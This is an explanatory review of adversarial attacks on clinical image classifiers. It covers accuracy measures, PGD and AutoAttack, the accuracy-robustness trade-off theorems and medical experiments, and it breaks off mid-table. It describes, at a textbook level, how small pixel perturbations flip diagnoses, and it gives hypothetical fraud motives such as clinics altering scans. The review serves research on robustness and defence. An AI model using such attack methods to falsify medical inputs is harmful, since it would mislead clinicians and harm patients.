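# Accuracy and adversarial susceptibility in clinical prediction models

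## What counts as an accurate clinical model, and what counts as flipping one?

A clinical prediction model is a program that takes information about a patient, such as a scan, laboratory values or a doctor's note, and returns a diagnosis or a level of risk. Many of the newer ones are deep neural networks trained on labelled examples. These networks can match specialists on some tasks and still give wrong answers after a tiny, well-chosen change in the input. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues gave an example in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019). They started with a photograph of a harmless mole, which a network labelled benign with more than 99% confidence. They added a faint pattern resembling static, which changed each pixel only slightly, if at all. The photograph looked the same to a human, but the network now labelled the mole malignant with 100% confidence.

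A flip occurs when a small change to a model's input changes its predicted class while the patient's true condition stays the same. Whether accurate models flip more easily than inaccurate ones depends a good deal on how one measures accuracy and ease of flipping.

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, give money as their first reason for concern. American insurers pay doctors and hospitals according to diagnostic codes, some providers "upcode" (choose the codes that pay most), and insurers spend millions trying to catch them. Suppose an insurer will pay for the removal of a mole only if a model confirms that surgery is necessary. A dishonest clinic could then profit by altering the photograph, especially if the mole is borderline, because no reviewer could prove the answer wrong. The motive is plausible, since a Florida dermatologist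 received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than three thousand unnecessary procedures. An insurer that has to cover eye surgery for every confirmed case could also alter mildly positive images so that the model classifies them as negative. Both attacks are hypothetical, and in their 2019 article Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this type in health care.

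They did show in 2018 that the attacks work. They built three models on the same standard image network. One detected diabetic retinopathy (eye damage from diabetes) in photographs of the retina, another detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, and the third detected melanoma in skin photographs. The models were right on 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6% of unaltered test images, respectively. Attacks with full access to the model reduced the accuracy of all three to 0%.

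Inputs can also change without any dishonesty. Laboratory assays drift, and a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle; Finlayson and colleagues count rotation to a particular angle among the changes that fool modern image networks. But they also stress that the static in the mole example has almost no probability of arising by chance, so a model that every deliberate attack fools may still cope well with ordinary noise. However, if a powerful attacker cannot cause an error, that is strong evidence that no accident will, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Random testing gives much weaker assurance, because a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion.

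### Accuracy on unaltered cases

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test cases that a model gets right. It is the most familiar measure, but in medicine it often makes a model look better than it is, because most patients in a test set may not have the disease. If 80 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, a model that always answers "no finding" has a clean accuracy of 92% but misses all 80 cases.

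Balanced accuracy corrects this by averaging sensitivity, the share of sick patients the model identifies as sick, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it identifies as healthy. The useless model has 0% sensitivity and 100% specificity, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. The correction matters in this field because medical datasets are typically small and imbalanced (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*).

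Both of these figures depend on where the developers put the cut-off between "sick" and "healthy", but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A value below 0.5 means that the model tends to score healthy patients above sick ones. This rarely happens by accident, but an attacker can cause it by pushing sick patients' scores down and healthy patients' scores up. In the full-access attacks of Finlayson and colleagues, the AUROC fell to 0.000 on all three tasks.

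One of their controls shows that accuracy can stay high when AUROC falls sharply. They pasted a patch from a real image, made without any adversarial calculation, onto each test image. On the chest X-rays, accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 92.1%, but AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, barely better than chance. The most likely explanation is that the classes were imbalanced, so the model still classified the many healthy patients correctly even though the patch had left it barely able to tell the two groups apart.

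Clean accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUROC do not measure how close a case lies to the point where the model's answer would change. Squeezing all of a model's scores into a narrow band around the cut-off, without changing their order or moving any across it, would leave all three measures unchanged.

### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

A definition of an attack has to limit how much the attacker can change the input, because swapping in a different patient's scan could also change the diagnosis. The usual perturbation limit, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed to any single input value, such as a pixel in an image. Finlayson and colleagues set ε at 0.02 in the units of their models' pixel inputs. If those inputs ran from 0 to 1, that would be about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Many papers write the limit directly in these steps,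 as 4/255 or 8/255.

Neither convention carries over to clinical measurements such as potassium or heart rate, where the meaning of ε depends on how the researchers rescaled the values before feeding them to the model. Two papers that both report results "at ε = 0.1" may therefore describe quite different attacks. For yes-or-no entries, such as the presence of a diagnosis code, capping the size of each change makes little sense, and Carlini and colleagues suggest counting the entries the attacker changes instead.

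In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) distinguish three definitions of a successful attack. The new prediction must differ from the old prediction, from the truth about the altered input, or from the truth about the original input. They argue that these definitions nearly coincide when the model is accurate and small changes to the input don't change the truth. Both conditions are less likely to hold in medicine than in photographs of cats and dogs. The melanoma model above was wrong on one image in eight even before any attack, and experts disagree about borderline scans, so the "true condition" is sometimes one panel's opinion.

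The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers, or to prepare the altered input on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. Finlayson and colleagues used the substitute method with a second network of the same design, and it reduced the models' accuracy to 0.01% on retinal photographs, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin photographs. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of security research on healthcare AI, judge that clinicians and nurses usually have only black-box access, so white-box results overstate what a dishonest clinic could do now. White-box attacks are still the better test of the model itself, because a model that withstands them will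 also withstand black-box attacks, while the reverse does not hold.

A claim such as "this model is 90% robust" is very little use on its own. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) offers a template for a claim that others could test, which specifies the accuracy, the ε and the attacker's access.

### How an attack finds the harmful change

According to *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, a 2024 paper on heart tracings, the commonest method under a per-value limit is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the version that Finlayson's group later followed. It repeats one update:

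$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here x is the original input, xᵗ is the altered version after t steps, and y is the correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For each pixel, the sign of the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a slight change would raise the loss. The attack uses only this sign and moves every pixel by a small step α in that direction. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the edge of the permitted range.

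If a pixel starts at 0.500, with ε = 0.02 and α = 0.005, four steps in the same direction take it to 0.520, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. Finlayson's group ran 20 such steps. The simpler fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes only one.

Each step helps only a little, and the damage comes from thousands of small, coordinated changes adding up. The method can still get stuck because the loss surface has many peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The same view of the problem leads to adversarial training, in which developers train the model on inputs altered to cause errors.

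The conjecture held up well for the networks they studied, but that does not mean one run of PGD is enough to test any model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two ways in which PGD fails. Its fixed step size may be badly chosen, and the usual loss goes flat when the model is extremely confident, so the gradient rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A developer can cause the second failure without making the model any safer, because multiplying all of a network's raw output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions but can make the gradient round to zero. In one case, Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant and got a much more accurate estimate of how weak the network was.

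Their remedy is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with settings fixed in advance. Two are improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's outputs. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. A case counts as flipped if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One model classified 93.52% of unaltered images correctly and 89.48% under the first of the improved PGD attacks at ε = 8/255, but none under the full ensemble.

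A failed attack shows only that this attack failed, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the real one. The bound gets tighter as the attacks get more varied, which is why AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, is more trustworthy than a single weak attack. Croce and Hein present it only as a minimum test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeats two criticisms from earlier work, that AutoAttack's changes can be large enough to detect easily and that its results depend on image resolution. AutoAttack also needs modification for clinical models that choose only between "disease" and "no disease". Its rescaling-proof loss divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest class scores, and a two-class model has no third score. The attack that uses this loss must therefore be altered or dropped, although it was the most dependable of the four in Croce and Hein's tests.

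### Three measures of susceptibility

Robust accuracy is the share of all test cases that a model still gets right after the worst change an attack finds within ε. Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases that flip. Researchers usually count only the cases the model originally got right, though Carlini and colleagues warn that this isn't always so. Distance to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change that flips a given case, with no fixed limit. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) uses the last two measures to compare 18 image models, treating a higher success rate or a smaller average change as a sign that a model is easier to attack.

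When the attack success rate covers only cases the model classified correctly before the attack, robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% (950 patients) | 85% (850 patients) |
| Attack success rate | 20% (190 flipped) | 12% (102 flipped) |
| Robust accuracy | 76% (760 still right) | 74.8% (748 still right) |

Model A has higher robust accuracy than model B, meaning it keeps more correct answers under attack. But A also has a higher attack success rate, meaning attacks flip a larger share of the answers it originally got right. Robust accuracy therefore favours accurate models, because they start with more correct answers.

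The success rate is also biased, but against the more accurate model. Suppose A gets right every patient that B gets right, and the attack flips the same 102 of those 850 patients in both models. A's other 88 flips must then come from the 100 patients whom only A diagnoses correctly, who are presumably hard cases near the boundary in any model. In that case A is no more fragile than B for any single patient. The attack has a higher success rate against A because A gets hard cases right, while B's errors on those cases don't count as flips. But the same totals would also fit if all of A's flips fell among the 850 shared patients, and A would then be weaker on them (about 22% flipped, against 12% for B). Only a comparison on the patients both models get right could distinguish these two possibilities.

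The ranking of A and B can also change with the limit ε, depending on how far their survivors lie from the boundary. If A's 760 survivors lie far from it and B's 748 lie just beyond ε, doubling the limit makes B lose all of its survivors and A none. If the distances are reversed, A loses all of its survivors instead. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found this kind of reordering in real networks tested on a standard set of small everyday photographs. At ε = 1/255, a network that had gone through adversarial training kept 62% of its answers right, against 57% for a network with a different protective training method. At 4/255 the second network led by 43% to 32%, and at 8/255 by 27% to 8%. Researchers commonly use all three limits. Risse and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve of errors against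 ε, which amounts to showing the distribution of distances. Of 22 recent conference papers on robustness that they checked, 12 gave results for only one limit.

Exact distances usually require too much computation for a large network, so researchers estimate them by attacking the model, and a weak attack overestimates them. All of these measures count the patients whose predictions flip or gauge the effort needed to flip them. The cohort-level susceptibility score, which some researchers have proposed for patient records, instead describes which measurements the attacks alter.

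### The separate forms of the question

"Are more accurate models easier to flip?" can mean at least three things, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

It can be a question about different models for the same task, all with standard training, which uses only unaltered data. This is the version that matters to a hospital choosing between products. But such models also differ in design, size and prior training, and those differences may fully explain a correlation between accuracy and flipping.

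The comparison can also be between one model before and after its developers harden it, for example by adversarial training. The design stays the same and only the training changes, which makes the comparison much cleaner. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the general-purpose defences then available materially reduced accuracy. Even if that were true of every defence, the most accurate unhardened models could still be the hardest unhardened models to flip. The loss of accuracy matters to a developer deciding whether to harden a model, but it doesn't help a buyer choose among unhardened ones.

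We can also compare tasks of different difficulty, asking whether a model that detects collapsed lungs more accurately than melanoma is also harder to fool about lungs. The 2018 experiments covered only three tasks and showed no consistent order, so they cannot establish a trend. Under white-box attack, all three models' accuracy fell to zero, so they could not be ranked. Under black-box attack, the model for skin photographs, which was the least accurate before the attack, got the most answers right (37.9%). The chest X-ray model, originally the most accurate, came second (15.1%), and the retinal model came last.

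Tasks differ in image resolution as well as difficulty. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the same images at several resolutions and found that attacks needed less distortion as resolution rose, so a high-resolution scan may be easier to attack than a low-resolution one, whatever the diagnosis. There are few studies for comparisons beyond imaging. Of the healthcare security studies that Chang and colleagues surveyed, 41.1% concerned diagnosis from images and about 2% concerned disease risk prediction.

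## Why might accuracy and resistance to small changes conflict?

A model can gain accuracy by using many weakly predictive patterns, but a small change to the input can reverse thousands of them at once. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a classification task and proved that small input changes can easily flip the predictions of any highly accurate model for it, whatever the model's design and however much data its developers have.

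### One clear sign and many faint hints

In a hypothetical study, half of the patients have a disease. Each scan contains one clear sign, such as the visible edge of a collapsed lung, that correctly shows whether the patient has the disease in 95% of cases. It also contains 10,000 faint hints, such as tiny differences in the brightness of single pixels. A doctor who reads only the clear sign is right 95% of the time, and slight changes in brightness don't affect her. A program that averages the hints can do better than the doctor, but it can lose this advantage if someone shifts all the hints slightly in the wrong direction.

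In the formal version, the true label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The clear sign x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d hints is a random number from a bell-shaped distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η (eta) is small:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

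With d = 10,000 hints and η = 0.03, a single hint falls on the correct side of zero only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at 0.03 but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01, so the mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and the average gives the right answer in more than 99% of patients. An attacker who can change each value by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can move every hint towards the wrong class. This shifts the mean from 0.03 to −0.03 and makes the average wrong in more than 99% of patients. The same change is far too small to turn the clear sign from +1 to −1.

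This defeats a model that uses only the hints. The theorem covers every possible model, and its proof is short. Let a be a model's error rate on unaltered patients whose clear sign is right, and b its error rate on unaltered patients whose clear sign is misleading, both averaged over the two classes. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

$$pa + (1-p)b \le \delta$$

Next, the attacker reverses the hints. A sick patient with the correct sign now has a "sick" sign and "healthy" hints. An unaltered healthy patient with a misleading sign has the same distribution of features, so the model predicts "sick" equally often for both. It makes this mistake for the healthy patient at rate b, so it is right about the altered sick patient at rate b. By the same reasoning, altered patients whose sign was misleading look like ordinary patients of the other class whose sign is correct, and the model is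 right about them only at rate a. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore pb + (1 − p)a.

Multiplying the first inequality by p/(1 − p) gives an upper limit on pb plus p²a/(1 − p). Because p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so the same limit applies to the accuracy under attack:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so a model with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. Among 1,000 patients, the sign is right for 950 and misleading for 50, and such a model makes only ten errors. It does best under attack if all ten are among the 50, an error rate of 20% in that group. After the attack, the other 950 patients look like patients with misleading signs, so the model gets only 20% of them right, which is 190 of the 1,000.

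A model with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% robust accuracy, while a model that uses only the clear sign has 95% clean and robust accuracy. Raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 76 points. Because this is only an upper limit, the theorem doesn't imply that inaccurate models' predictions are hard to flip. A model with 80% clean accuracy could also misclassify every case under attack.

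*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the altered inputs in this task are not proper adversarial examples. After the attack, the hints point so strongly to the wrong class that even an ideal observer, who knew the distribution perfectly but not the patient, would choose that class. The model is therefore arguably right about the input it received. I think this objection is weaker in medicine, because a patient whose scan has been edited still has the disease and gets the wrong diagnosis.

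Tsipras and colleagues also found this conflict in models trained on real images. They trained a simple linear model to tell handwritten fives from sevens. With standard training, it gave weight even to pixels that had only a faint connection with the digit. With adversarial training, it ignored pixels whose connection fell below a threshold that depended on ε. When they used standard training on only the most informative pixels and then added weaker ones, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a larger network had 92.20% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 after standard training. After adversarial training, it had 79.57% and 41.93%.

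### Splitting the errors in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, offered a way to keep track of where a model loses cases under attack:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy, and natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of cases that the model gets right but an attacker can push across the decision boundary because they lie within ε of it. Robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error. Model A in the earlier table had 5% natural error and 19% boundary error, for a robust error of 24%. Model B had 15% natural error and 10.2% boundary error, for a robust error of 25.2%.

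In principle, a model could bring both terms of this equation to zero, so the equation itself doesn't create a conflict. Whether any model can do this depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the interval is divided into strips of width ε that alternate between negative and positive. A rule that follows the strips exactly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within ε of a boundary. A rule that always predicts "positive" has 50% natural error and 50% robust error, and no rule has a lower robust error.

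Their training method, TRADES, puts a price on each type of error:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)Y\big) + \max_{X' \in B(X,\varepsilon)} \phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here f(X) is the model's score, Y is the true label, and φ is a penalty that falls as its argument rises. The first term penalises wrong answers on the original input. The second penalises any difference between the scores for the original and the worst altered copy X′, without using the true label. A smaller λ puts more weight on resistance. Other researchers usually write the weight as β, where a larger β means more resistance.

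In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) raised β from 1 to 6 on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a few broad classes. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 92.27% to 88.92%, while accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack rose from 79.90% to 82.13%.

### Patterns that predict well and break easily

The faint hints in the artificial task are non-robust features, meaning patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a tiny change can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such patterns are common in standard datasets and directly explain adversarial examples.

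In their best-known experiment, the researchers train a model on labels that look wrong. They alter a photograph of a dog slightly until a trained network classifies it as, say, a cat, then label it "cat", although it still looks like a dog to any human. They do this for the whole training set, choosing each new class at random, and train a second network on the result. The second network classifies ordinary, correctly labelled photographs well. Since the visible content of its training images was unrelated to their labels, it must have learned from the tiny alterations. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, found that networks trained this way on medical images also beat chance.

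Stopping a model from using the patterns that attacks exploit will usually reduce its accuracy if those patterns really predict the label. If attacks instead exploit faults in one particular network, repairing the faults should not reduce accuracy. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, published in 2026, argues that both kinds of attack exist, with some altered inputs containing non-robust features of another class and others only exploiting blind spots in one network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues' theory doesn't cover the second kind.

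It is also unclear how strange these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things humans recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The equivalent in a scan might be a short stretch of a lesion's border. If a network relies on that stretch, its prediction is easy to flip, but a network that uses the whole border could be just as accurate and harder to flip. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) uses a harder test of usefulness, whether a network can learn good general representations of images from non-robust features alone, as it can from ordinary ones.

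### The case that the conflict is avoidable

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, still includes a version of Tsipras and colleagues' result as a theorem. But the theorem shows only that the conflict exists for some tasks, and Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary image classification is not one of them.

They measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class, taking the largest difference in any pixel. If two classes lie at least 2ε apart, an attacker who moves an image by less than ε cannot bring it closer to the other class than to its own. A rule that assigns every input to the nearest class would then be perfectly accurate and impossible to flip within ε. The distances were large enough in all four datasets:

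| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes (training images) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The house-number figure excludes three of 73,257 examples, including a duplicate image with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet also has a few duplicates and noisy images. Yang and colleagues add that the bound in the artificial task holds only when ε is at least the distance between a hint's average values in the two classes, while real attacks use an ε much smaller than the distance between real classes.

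I don't think this measurement rules out the mechanism, because the artificial data would also pass the test. With 10,000 noisy hints per patient, even the closest pair of cases with opposite labels in a sample of 50,000 would almost certainly differ by more than 3 on at least one hint, which is 50 times the ε that defeats every accurate model on this task. A rule built from the positions of all the cases in the sample could resist small changes to every one of them and still fail on the next patient. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't guarantee accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution unless the sampled images represent it well.

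Their own networks also lost accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, from 93.81% with standard training to 83.51% with adversarial training. But the adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of its training images correctly, so most of its errors came from a failure to generalise to new images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, improved generalisation. On images of house numbers, it raised the clean accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. Standard training with dropout reached 96.66% clean accuracy, so dropout narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

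In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) trace the trade-off to limited data. They observe that researchers usually choose changes too small for a human to notice, so humans are both accurate and robust classifiers. The trade-off therefore can't be a property of the task.

Adding correct training examples can make a model worse. Suppose a risk score depends only on measurement 1, so the true weights are 1 for measurement 1 and 0 for measurement 2. The training data contain no information about either weight, and the method chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets both to 0. Suppose we then add one correct example in which both measurements are 1 and the score is 1. The method now sets both weights to one half, which moves the first closer to its true value and the second further away. If measurement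 2 has more than three times the variance of measurement 1 between patients, the model's total error goes up. Adversarial training can have the same effect because it also adds correctly labelled examples that the developer didn't choose for their effect on clean accuracy.

More data should then shrink the loss of accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and standard training on CIFAR-10 did shrink as they used larger training sets. This seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Tsipras and colleagues that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples, especially on handwritten digits, and reduced it when there were many. Both findings could be right if the gap first grows and then shrinks as data is added, but neither group could show that it would close.

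Robust self-training is a partial remedy, in which a model with standard training labels many unlabelled cases and the developer trains the robust model on these as well as the labelled ones. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this removes the trade-off for linear regression without noise. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every training-set size. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that it removes most of the trade-off in a simpler artificial problem. The unlabelled cases seem to matter, since Yang and colleagues got at most 85.49% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a version that used only labelled data, even with dropout.

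A third explanation is that the models are too simple. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, trace this idea to Nakkiran, who proved a similar conflict for linear classifiers on a particular task. They show that a completely flexible classifier loses little accuracy when ε is small. The boundary of the best robust classifier stays within a constant times ε of the ideal boundary if that boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners.

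Morris and colleagues describe Tsipras and colleagues' bound as a result about linear classifiers, but the proof above does not assume a linear model. The two results are compatible because, in the artificial task, ε is as large as the distance between the average hints of the two classes, so a boundary that moves by about ε can cross the entire gap. The new theorem would also require between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ samples for ten inputs and ε = 0.1, and a scan has many thousands of inputs.

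### What robust image models still give up

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is the best current measurement of how much accuracy models lose on ordinary photographs when they are made resistant to small changes. It compares the clean accuracy of all 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack, with that of ordinary models of the same or a similar design. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

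| Dataset and ε | Average clean accuracy lost, in points | Clean accuracy of the most robust model | Its robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.59 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 17.47 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.52 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Only two models beat their ordinary counterparts, by 0.40 points or less. About half of the comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but all the ImageNet comparisons are exact matches. Among exact matches, the average loss is 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.96 on CIFAR-100. The leaderboard has no models from after 2024, so newer methods might do better.

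Progress since 2018 suggests that much of the accuracy lost in early robust training was avoidable. The network that Tsipras and colleagues trained to resist attacks had 79.57% clean and 41.93% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best model on the leaderboard scores far higher on both, even though it is tested against a stronger attack. The two numbers could not have risen together if the data had made the 2018 trade-off unavoidable. However, the best model's clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model, and nobody knows how much of that gap better methods could remove.

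### Do these replies hold for medicine?

If a radiologist can see a collapsed lung before and after a tiny change to the X-ray, then an accurate and robust way of reading the X-ray exists. This condition holds fairly well for visible lesions. Medical datasets are typically small, so limited data is also a plausible explanation for the conflict. A hospital with many unlabelled scans could try robust self-training.

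But the radiologist's example proves only that a model that resists small changes can be as accurate as the radiologist. Tsipras and colleagues point out that some models beat humans on benchmarks, possibly by using brittle patterns that humans ignore. If a doctor is right 95% of the time and a model 99%, we can't infer from the doctor's resistance to small changes that a model could keep the extra four points under attack. The separation argument is also less secure in medicine, because Yang and colleagues measured clean, curated datasets and warned against relying on them, while medical data normally include borderline scans on which experts disagree.

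Two patients can have the same age, diagnoses and laboratory results, yet one dies in hospital and the other goes home. For outcomes like this, the two classes overlap, so no distance separates them and Yang and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply. Doctors can't predict these deaths perfectly either, so they aren't an example of a predictor that is both perfectly accurate and resistant to small changes. Raghunathan and colleagues also assume that a small change to the input leaves the probability of each outcome the same. That is true if someone mistypes a potassium level, but a patient whose potassium has really risen may be at greater risk, and a good model's prediction should reflect that.

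Accuracy and robustness don't always conflict when classes overlap. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, studied two classes with overlapping bell-shaped distributions. When the classes are equally common, the best robust model loses accuracy on unaltered data only if it has to weigh the measurements differently from the best ordinary model. If all the measurements are equally informative and equally noisy, both models can weigh them the same way. In practice some measurements are much stronger predictors than others, so some loss is likely.

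The loss of accuracy can be much larger for the rarer class, which matters when predicting hospital deaths because most patients survive. One of their examples has four strong features and 48 weak ones, and one class is about seven times as common as the other. The best ordinary model misclassifies fewer than 0.1% of cases in each class. On unaltered data, the best robust model still makes almost no errors on the common class but misclassifies half of the rare one. Its overall accuracy on that data would be about 94%.

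## Among medical image models trained in the ordinary way, do the most accurate flip most easily?

Experiments on medical images give no good reason to think that the most accurate models flip most easily. Several research groups have compared models with almost the same accuracy on unaltered images and found that one keeps most of its correct answers under attack while another loses nearly all of them. Something other than accuracy must cause those differences. But because the models were so close in accuracy, we can learn little from these experiments about the effect of a large accuracy gap. The belief that more accurate models are more fragile comes mainly from tests on everyday photographs.

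### Eighteen networks on everyday photographs

For *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues attacked 18 networks trained on ImageNet. For each network they took photographs that it classified correctly, picked a wrong class at random and searched for the smallest change that would make the network choose that class. They then fitted a curve to six of the networks:

$$\text{smallest change} = 0.029 \,\ln(\text{error rate}) + 0.062$$

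The size of a change here is the largest shift in any one pixel, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For AlexNet, a network from 2012 with 56.9% clean accuracy, the curve gives a smallest change of about 0.038, or nearly ten of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. For NASNet, the most accurate network at 82.7%, the smallest change is about 0.011, or fewer than three steps. On this curve, halving the error rate lowers the smallest change by 0.02.

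The weak point is that the researchers chose only the six networks on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other network beat on both accuracy and resistance. Of any two networks on that frontier, the more accurate must be easier to flip, since otherwise it would beat the other on both counts. The curve would therefore slope the same way even if accuracy and resistance were unrelated across all 18 networks.

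Networks away from the frontier fit the rule less well. MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network designed for phones, classified 59.1% of photographs correctly, only slightly more than AlexNet. But it was among the easiest to flip, and AlexNet was the hardest. Within the ResNet family, the deeper versions were more accurate and also slightly harder to flip. Su and colleagues concluded that a network's family matters more than its size for how easily it flips.

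The researchers ruled out the possibility that accurate networks looked easier to flip only because they classified more of the hard cases correctly. The trend remained on 327 photographs that all 18 networks classified correctly. The networks take images of different sizes, and higher resolution can by itself make an image easier to attack, but the researchers adjusted only one of their two distance measures for this.

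Their results also show that success rates can be misleading. When they required the wrong class to win by a wide fixed margin, attacks on MobileNet-0.50-160 almost never succeeded, even though a tiny change was enough to flip its prediction. Networks differ in the range of their raw scores, so the same margin is harder to reach in some than in others.

Later papers have mostly repeated the claim. *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (2022) uses the published results for the same 18 networks as evidence for a general law that accuracy and robustness conflict, but adds no new attacks on them. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) supports the conflict with evidence that training methods designed to increase robustness reduce accuracy on unaltered images. That evidence compares one model before and after such training, rather than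 different models trained in the ordinary way.

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes an experiment with the opposite result, in which Rozsa and colleagues attacked eight ImageNet networks in three ways and found that the more accurate ones were generally harder to flip. Like Su and colleagues, they included AlexNet, two VGG networks and a 152-layer ResNet, so the choice of networks can't fully explain the disagreement. The attacks may explain it, since Su and colleagues searched for the smallest change that worked and almost always found one, while a weaker attack can make a network seem harder to flip than it is.

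### Equal accuracy, unequal resistance

Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, extended the comparison to medicine. They further trained three ImageNet-pretrained networks to sort skin lesions into ten classes, using half of a library of 1,300 images for training and the rest for testing. They then used three attacks, including FGSM, on separately trained networks to make altered images, and tested each of the three networks on them.

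| Network | Clean accuracy | With random noise | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
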